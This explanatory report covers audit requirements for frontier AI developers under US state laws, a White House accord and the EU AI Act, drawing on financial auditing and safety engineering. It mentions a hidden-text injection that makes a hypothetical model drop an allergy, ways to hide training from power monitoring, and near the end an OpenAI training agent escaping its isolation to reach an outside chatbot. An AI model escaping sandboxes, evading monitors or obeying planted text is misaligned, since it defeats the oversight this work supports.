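# Auditing standards for AI systems: scope, transparency and effects on adoption

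## What an audit is and who now requires one

An audit is an independent, evidence-based examination of an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. In a financial audit, for example, an accounting firm compares a company's books with a set of accounting rules and signs an opinion, which investors read because they cannot go through the books themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar demand. They publish long documents about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take, but hardly anyone outside the company can check them. In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state to regulate the largest developers and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September six companies promised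 the White House that they would bring in external auditors too.

An audit needs five parts: an independent auditor, an auditee, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The auditee is the organisation being examined, and the auditor must be independent of it. The criteria are the rules, standards or claims the auditor checks against, such as a statute, a technical standard or the auditee's own public statements. The evidence is whatever the auditor collects to decide whether the auditee meets the criteria, such as records, interviews, test results or the model itself. The conclusion is written for people who did not take part in the audit. Auditors use the word "assurance" for the degree of confidence the conclusion gives those people, which depends on the strength of the evidence. A company that appoints its own staff as examiners has carried out an internal review, an expert without criteria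 can offer only an opinion, and a report that goes only to management is consulting.

People in AI policy often use the word more loosely than this. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, treats auditing, assessing, evaluating and verifying AI systems as closely related work done by outside parties. It expects outsiders to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than a company's own reviewers. It also warns that assessors still find it very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. Which of these checks took place matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to use a model.

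### One model, six checks

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model called Larch, and a hospital wants to use it to summarise patients' records and draft discharge letters. The company has published its test results and a statement that it followed its own safety policy before the release. The hospital's managers want to know whether to believe the company and, separately, whether Larch will do these tasks well enough.

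An evaluation measures what a model does on a fixed set of tasks. For example, Larch might answer 94% of 2,000 questions about medicines correctly. The hospital can use that score to compare this version of Larch with a rival on those questions, but not to judge how well Larch performs on the hospital's own records, which are full of abbreviations and contradictions. If the company ran the evaluation itself, the hospital also cannot tell whether the company tried five sets of questions and published only the best result.

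Red-teamers look for failures by acting as an attacker or a careless user. They might discover that a sentence hidden in a scanned referral letter makes Larch leave a penicillin allergy out of its summary. This is very useful to the hospital, which can now screen incoming documents, but a single failure is little evidence of how often failures happen. If the red team finds nothing in a week, Larch may be robust, or the team may have been too small to find its failures.

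The company's own safety staff have more access than anyone else. In an internal review, they can read training records, question the engineers and perhaps delay the release. The hospital benefits if they do this well, but it has no way to know whether they did, because the reviewers work for the company that wants to sell Larch.

Some government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test powerful models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. They look mainly for threats to public safety and national security, such as hacking ability or help with biological weapons. If they had tested Larch, the hospital would know that the government had a chance to warn of such threats, but it would learn nothing more about how Larch handles discharge letters. The detailed findings might well stay confidential.

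A certificate states that something meets a standard, and it stays valid for a period. A certification body could certify that the company's management of AI risks meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. The hospital's buyers would then have reason to think that the company makes named people responsible for risks and reviews the risks regularly. A company can do all of that and still release a model that gets doses wrong. Certifiers normally carry out an audit before they issue a certificate, but the certificate records only that the company passed, while an audit report gives a reasoned conclusion about particular claims.

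An auditor of Larch would start from the claim that the company ran every test its safety policy requires and fixed the serious problems before release. The auditor asks for the test logs, reruns a few of the tests, interviews the staff who signed off, and reports that the claim holds, or that it holds except for two tests the company skipped. The hospital then knows how far it can trust the company's published account. It does not know whether Larch is safe on its wards unless the audit criteria include clinical safety, because auditors report only on what the criteria cover. Auditors can use evaluations, red-team findings and internal reviews as evidence, but such evidence does not amount to an audit on its own.

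### Frontier developers and their documents

Most of the new rules concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of what an auditor would check is in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It typically names the capabilities that worry the company, sets thresholds for them, and states which safeguards the company will apply when a model crosses one. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies write both documents themselves and began publishing them voluntarily. The California law that made such documents compulsory includes the legislators' finding that the major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

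### What the state laws have in common

California moved first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach: the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify what they say. New York and Illinois followed the model closely, often word for word.

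The definitions are narrow. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

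All three laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If Larch garbled discharge letters one patient at a time, the harm would fall outside this definition.

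A large frontier developer in any of the three states must publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Materially false statements about these matters are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

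New York's law is stricter than California's in places, but neither state requires an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The registration section of the code, the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs.

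The table gives the position in December 2026 for these laws, the White House accord and the European Union's AI Act.

| Rule and dates | Who must comply | Subject of the check | Who checks | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Publication of the required documents, compliance with the developer's own framework, incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General; no auditor | Framework; transparency report for each new model | $1 million per violation |
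| New York RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and Attorney General; no auditor | As in California, plus a state list of registered developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
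| Illinois SB 315; in force from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same | Compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements; incident reports within 72 hours, outside the audit | Independent third party, every year; state emergency agency and Attorney General | As in New York, plus a summary of the audit findings and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
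| White House accord; signed 29 September 2026, deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Internal team, external auditor or evaluator, board committee | Roadmap and timeline for technical controls | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Providers of such models on the EU market, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" | Documentation, copyright policy, risk assessment, security, incident reports | European Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators in some cases under the code of practice | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

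### The Illinois audit

Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for independent audits. Under Section 10(d), a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with Section 10, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

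The words "this Section" limit the audit to Section 10, which contains the duties to write, publish and comply with a framework, publish transparency reports, submit summaries of internal risk and avoid false statements. Because compliance with the framework is one of these duties, the auditor must check more than whether the framework is on the website. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them.

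The developer mostly decides what the framework says. The statute lists ten subjects, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, and criticize a company that falls slightly short of a stronger one.

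The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though the Act does not name any. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor's fee, which may not depend on the result.

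The developer must also give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may insist on security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies.

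The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must describe and explain any material deviations and offer any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real power. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and how these are managed, and explain the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

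Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may make redactions needed for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the statute grants it "with redactions", so the officials who can sue may know less than the auditor. The drafters evidently expected the state to receive some unredacted copies and working papers anyway, because they exempted both from freedom-of-information requests.

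The statute sets a date when developers must start hiring auditors but no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report could appear well after January 2028. A bad report is not in itself a violation, but the Attorney General can seek penalties if a developer has no audit done, publishes a non-compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. If an auditor found that a developer had broken its framework, the report would give the Attorney General a signed account of the breach, so this ground for penalties may turn out to be the most forceful.

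Other states have started with the auditors. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that California enacted two measures in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The group also reports that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how to license auditors. None of these measures requires a developer to commission an audit.

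### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to ensure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

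Because the accord says "or evaluator", a firm that ran tests on a model and handed over the scores could arguably satisfy it without comparing anything with stated criteria. Journalists who read the accord also described the outsider's task differently. Mascellino describes it as assessing whether the controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The first is a job for an auditor with access to the company's procedures, while the second is closer to an evaluation of the model.

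*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. As in Illinois, there is a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit.

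Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord's text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord also has the advantage of coming a year before the Illinois statute. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have hired an outside auditor before any law requires them to.

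### Europe and the federal proposals

The EU's AI Act reaches further than the American laws and relies less on auditors. Under the timetable in the 2024 regulation, the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models. A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, including with adversarial methods, and must reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

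In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent outside evaluators. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. These measures give regulators a lot to examine, but they do not amount to a yearly audit with a public conclusion. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the Californian and New York laws as regimes based on disclosure.

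Fines can be much larger in Europe than under the state laws. A first penalty of $1 million in Illinois or New York is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that the state laws treat as large. A company with $50 billion in revenue would face the same first penalty in those states, but a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe.

Two proposals for federal legislation, the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act, were pending in December 2026. How much either would change for developers depends partly on whether it requires audits. The Illinois statute lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Those audits would have to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, although the state's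 own audit does not cover incident reporting. California and New York do not require a federal law to include audits, but they allow substitution only for the rules on reporting incidents. A federal law that required only disclosure could therefore simplify incident reporting in those two states but leave the Illinois audit requirement in place, unless Congress overrode state law.

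## What financial auditing offers

The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and most such standards come from accounting. Modern financial auditing developed in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were financing American railroads. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers and treats finance as perhaps the richest source of lessons for them. Some of the lessons are warnings from scandals such as Enron and Wirecard.

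### From assertions to an opinion

A financial audit starts from the company's own financial statements. Suppose a furniture maker reports an inventory worth $6 million. That figure contains several claims, which auditors call assertions: the furniture exists, the company owns it, the records include all of it, and it is worth $6 million. Auditors need separate evidence for each claim, because counting chairs in the warehouse can show that they exist but not that anyone will buy them.

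IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026) is the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard. It requires managers to acknowledge, before the audit begins, that they are responsible for the accounts and the controls behind them, and that they must give the auditor all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff.

The auditor then works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Cash is easy to check against a bank's records. Inventory is riskier, because old designs may now be worth less than they cost to make.

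The auditor must also decide how large an error must be to matter. An error or omission is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, or $200,000 for the furniture maker. Three overstatements of $80,000 each would therefore be material together but not separately. The nature of an error counts as well as its size, so a $10,000 bribe may be material. Auditors don't promise to find errors that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole.

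The auditor next examines the company's internal controls, the routines meant to prevent or catch errors. For example, the furniture maker may forbid paying a supplier until a second employee has matched the invoice to a delivery note. The auditor checks a sample of past payments to see whether this happened. If it did, the auditor can test fewer of the figures directly, but must still test some, because employees can collude and managers can override the rules.

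In direct tests, the auditor counts stock, recalculates totals, and writes to banks and customers to confirm what the banks hold and the customers owe. The auditor needs reliable evidence as well as enough of it, since one letter from a bank may be stronger evidence than a hundred documents from a dishonest warehouse manager.

An audit ends with one of four opinions. An unmodified or "clean" opinion means the accounts follow the accounting rules in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they do so except for a particular problem, such as one warehouse that the auditor couldn't visit. If material errors run through the accounts, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which warns readers not to rely on them. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence and undetected errors might be just as widespread, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion.

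### Limited and reasonable assurance

A clean audit opinion gives reasonable assurance, which the international standard defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. To reach it, the auditor must gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of passing materially wrong accounts to "an acceptably low level". The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, uses almost the same test in *AS 1101*, and neither standard sets a numerical limit for the risk.

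Limited assurance is weaker than the assurance an audit gives. Accountants give it after a review, in which they mostly question managers and look for figures that seem out of line. US listed companies have their quarterly accounts reviewed and their annual accounts audited. After a review, the accountant reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts need material changes, so the value of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly they looked.

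Brundage and colleagues use the same term for the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, but acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it gives outsiders more than a company's self-assessment does.

### The audit risk model

How much direct testing is enough? Auditors often plan it with a formula, which AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives as a product of three risks:

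AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk (IR) is the risk that such an error arises, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that those controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own tests miss it. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, because they belong to the company, but can lower detection risk by testing more or better.

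If an auditor aims for an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. In 100 such cases, 80 would develop a material error and the controls would catch 40 of them. The auditor can miss at most 5 of the remaining 40.

If the auditor can't rely on the controls, control risk rises to 1. All 80 errors then reach the auditor, who must still catch all but 5, so detection risk must fall to 0.0625. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor must test controls to rely on them and assess control risk below the maximum. An auditor who assumed a control risk of 0.5 without testing, when the controls did nothing, would miss 10 errors instead of 5, and the real audit risk would be 10%.

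The 5% target is a share of all audits, so the share of clean opinions that are wrong can be higher. In the example with working controls, 60 of the 100 companies have correct accounts and 5 have errors that the auditor missed. If the auditor never objects to correct accounts, 5 of 65 clean opinions are wrong, or about 8%. If the controls do nothing, only 20 companies have correct accounts, and 5 of 25 clean opinions are wrong, or 20%. To reduce that to 5%, the auditor could miss only about one error in 76. A target borrowed from accounting may therefore be too lax for a young industry with high inherent risk and untried controls.

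These numbers are judgements. IAASA's standard describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement, and says only that some auditors find a mathematical model useful for planning. Accountants have long experience of how often inventories are wrong, but nobody has comparable experience with AI developers. In AI audits, the formula is therefore more useful for showing which way the work should shift than for calculating how much to do.

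### Auditing one claim about Larch

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a system card can serve as the financial statement, and the developer's safety and security measures as the internal controls. Suppose the developer claims in the system card for Larch, the imaginary model that the hospital wants to buy, that the model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon when its safeguards are on.

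The auditor first splits the card's claim into assertions: that the company ran the tests its framework requires, that it ran them on the version it released, that the card reports all the results, including the unfavorable ones, and that "meaningful help" means the same in the card as in the framework.

Inherent risk is the risk that the claim would be false without the safeguards. The auditor sets it at 0.8 because Larch answered most of the experts' dangerous questions when the company switched the safeguards off. The main control is a filter that screens questions and answers. The auditor checks that the filter covers every product built on Larch, tests it with some forbidden requests, and finds out who can turn it off. If these checks go well, the auditor might set control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.125. The auditor has specialists attack the released system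 and compares the raw results with the card.

If engineers can turn the filter off without leaving a record, the auditor can no longer rely on it and has to halve the detection risk. One way to do this might be to give the specialists more time to attack more versions of the product in more languages.

The auditor gives a clean opinion if the evidence supports the claim. The opinion is qualified if the claim fails only in a version sold to one customer, adverse if the results in the card came from a different model, and a disclaimer if the company won't hand over the logs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do.

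The comparison is slightly off. The furniture maker's controls protect the accuracy of its accounts and aren't why customers buy its chairs, whereas Larch's filter is part of the product, and the card describes it. A company with an excellent filter can still publish a misleading card, so the auditor also needs to examine the controls over the card, such as who copies results into it and whether a manager can leave out a bad one.

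### Missing rules and a missing unit

Accountants have agreed how to calculate the figures they audit, so they can say when one is wrong. AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria of that kind, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If two developers report different levels of the same danger, both may be correct by their own methods.

Even the amount of computing used to train a model depends on the rules for counting it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) found only two published sets of guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the other a draft from the European Commission. The two disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The industry guidelines allow the developer to leave out the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues give the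 example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which they say V3 partly learned.

The proposed standards would count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, except openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to keep an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a reason for every estimate and exemption, but they would not have to publish any secrets. Accountants already accept reasoned estimates when they put a "fair value" on assets that have no market price.

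Financial auditors in the United States also worked for decades without official accounting standards, and their current standards still allow criteria drawn from laws, industry practice and professional literature. Under a compliance framework, the auditor checks only whether the company followed the rules. Under a fair presentation framework, the company may also have to disclose more than the rules require, or in extremely rare cases depart from them, to give a fair overall picture. The Illinois audit is of the compliance kind, so it can start before anyone agrees on common rules, but it does little to help a buyer compare developers. A future standard could adopt the fair presentation test, with auditors judging whether a system card gives a fair picture of the risks, including those that the developer's framework doesn't mention.

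Materiality is harder to transfer to AI auditing. Accountants can add up errors in dollars, but a skipped test, an overstated refusal rate and an unrecorded change to a filter have no common unit. The numbers that the state laws put on catastrophic risk measure harm, not mistakes in a report.

An auditor could instead ask whether an error would have changed a decision. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the card reports 12% and the true score is 14%, the error is probably immaterial. If the card reports 19% and the true score is 21%, an error of the same size has let the company avoid the safeguards. This approach follows the accountants' definition closely, but it works only where a framework contains clear thresholds, and it doesn't provide a way to combine ten small errors.

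### Computing power as a ledger

Double-entry bookkeeping makes it hard to hide transactions. When a furniture maker sells a table for $500, it records $500 more in cash and $500 more in sales, and the two sides of the books must agree. The bank also has its own record of the money. If an AI developer deletes the log of an embarrassing test, there is no matching entry to expose the gap. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the proposed FRONTIER Act would begin too late without independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

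The nearest substitute is compute accounting, which checks declared uses of computing power against the total. This is possible because a set of chips can do only so much work in a month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the ideal as declared uses that add up to 100% of the computing that took place. An auditor can then also support a claim that a developer did not carry out a training run above some limit. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, if verified workloads fill the whole capacity of the developer's data centres and none belongs to such a run, there was no room for one.

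Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and can account for 70 million of those hours, including idle time. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the developer could have performed about 7 × 10^24 operations in the missing 2 million hours, or 7% of the 10^26 at which the state laws begin to apply. It would need almost 14 months of such gaps to train a model above the threshold in secret, though it could fine-tune an existing model in an afternoon.

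Even honest records may not match the computation actually performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares as 10^25 operations but that may really have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count the repeated work, while earlier guidelines would leave it out. This choice can determine whether a model crosses the legal threshold. At the same ratio, a model reported at 0.8 × 10^26 operations would really have used 1.2 × 10^26, enough to cross it.

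An auditor also needs a second record that the developer did not write. A cloud bill can serve as that record when a company rents its computing. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers planted unrecorded AI use of up to 8% in a bill, along with price errors and late charges. They compared the bill with the customer's own meter readings and recovered the hidden amount to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill. This is encouraging, but the method depends on a bill from another company, which a developer that owns its data centres doesn't receive.

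Chips could provide the record themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed measurements of the work they do in training. Electricity use could also serve as a record, since an outside company usually owns the meter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines whether monitors could find undeclared training by accounting for the power on a national grid, but it does not cover sites that generate their own.

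*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers sites that monitors already know about. Training makes a site's power use rise and fall regularly, about 0.9 times a second in one illustration, while answering customers' questions does not. But filtering out fluctuations near that frequency would hide the training run, so an auditor could not treat steady power use as proof that no training was taking place.

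Compute accounting is still technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors in less demanding audits to accept developers' figures without verifying them. Even perfect records would show only how much computing took place. They could miss an employee who disables a safety feature or carries a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, because either act uses almost no computing.

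### Harms that samples miss

A financial auditor can usually see where the big errors might be. The furniture maker's auditor can inspect every large item and sample the small ones, and an inventory recorded at $6 million cannot be overstated by more than $6 million. Conversations with Larch have no comparable figure attached to show which could do the most harm. If one conversation in 100 million helps someone carry out an attack, it could do more harm than all the others together, and a random sample of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

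Accountants face a similar problem with debts that a company has left off its books, because there is no entry to inspect and no upper limit on the amount. They look for these debts indirectly, for instance by checking payments made after year-end for bills that belonged to the previous year. An AI auditor can likewise search where the worst failures are likely instead of sampling evenly.

Another reply is to demand a lower audit risk. If the target were 0.5% instead of 5%, and inherent and control risks stayed the same, detection risk would have to be 0.0125, which means the team of specialists could miss only one dangerous failure in 80. No auditor could show that a team is that reliable.

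A narrower claim is more realistic. An auditor may be able to check whether the filter was running on every server throughout the year without having seen the one disastrous conversation. The auditor could then conclude that the safeguards existed and operated as the company described. This is probably the best use of the accountants' method for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards were good enough, which is what most readers want to know.

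### The expectations gap

Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what auditors undertake to do. Many people believe that a clean opinion guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors undertake much less under IAASA's standard. They may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, are not trained to spot forgeries, and have no power to search a building. Their opinion doesn't mean the company is well run or will survive.

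Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, two weeks after the accounting firm KPMG signed a clean opinion on its accounts. Senate Democrats later faulted KPMG and suggested that auditors should have given stronger warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Report on SVB Fails to Recognize Accounting Illiteracy* (2025) disputes that criticism. The bank had lost billions on bonds as interest rates rose, but accounting rules let it report many of them at cost and give their market value in the notes. An auditor could therefore find that the bank had followed the rules even though it was in serious danger.

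Part of the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what they deliver comes from auditors falling short of their own standards, rather than from mistaken expectations. American auditors must plan their work to give reasonable assurance against material fraud as well as honest error. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US securities regulator (SEC), criticises shortcomings in how they have done so.

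The gap could easily be wider for AI. Financial statements describe the past, but a hospital that reads "Larch passes independent audit" will want to know how Larch will behave on its wards next month, even if the auditor looked only at precautions against catastrophes. Clear wording in the audit report would help, though accountants have used standard wording for decades and the misunderstanding persists. On fraud, Brundage and colleagues argue that either an AI audit report can state openly that the audit doesn't cover some kinds of deception, or someone has to pay for unusually deep access and much harder testing.

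## What safety engineering offers

An auditor using accountants' methods can establish that Larch's filter ran all year, but not that it was good enough. Safety engineers have worked for decades on how to tell whether a safeguard is good enough, because operators of aircraft and nuclear reactors need to know before they start. Their main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator or independent assessor tries to find flaws in it.

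### Hazards and risks

A safety case begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could do harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. At the hospital, Larch's tendency to drop details when it shortens a record is a hazard. Dropping a penicillin allergy from a discharge letter is a hazardous event, and the risk depends on how often this happens and how badly patients react.

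Engineers first decide where the system begins and ends. If the hospital analysed only the model, it would miss the scanner that cuts off the bottom line of a page and the records software that hides Larch's warnings. AI researchers often analyse only the model, too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of the measures used in responsible AI applied to the model and 3% to the full system.

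The best response to a hazard is to eliminate it. The hospital could do this for allergies by copying them straight from the patient's record and never letting Larch write that part of the letter. Misstated doses are harder to eliminate, but the hospital can reduce the risk by having a pharmacist check each letter. Staff record every hazard in a hazard log, along with what they have done about it. The remaining danger is the residual risk, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

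British regulators use the ALARP principle, which requires an operator to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator may stop adding precautions only when the next one would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the principle to resolve a puzzle about extreme risks, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite harm seems infinitely bad. It only partly resolves the puzzle, because hardly any precaution would cost grossly more than preventing a catastrophe is worth. British guidance also sets a ceiling. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is considered intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. The American state laws on AI contain no such ceiling.

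### Layers of defence and near misses

Engineers assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they use several, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose Larch's filter misses one dangerous request in 100 and a separate monitor misses one in 20. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets past both. But if the company built both from the same underlying model, a trick that gets past the filter will probably get past the monitor too, and the true figure could be close to one in 100. An assessor therefore spends a lot of time looking for causes that could make several safeguards fail at once.

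OpenAI has organised its precautions this way, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company trains its models to behave as intended, isolates them from systems they shouldn't reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it can't yet count on the model's good behaviour.

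On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation by using a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, which let it send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. One layer of protection had caught the failure of another, though rather slowly. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

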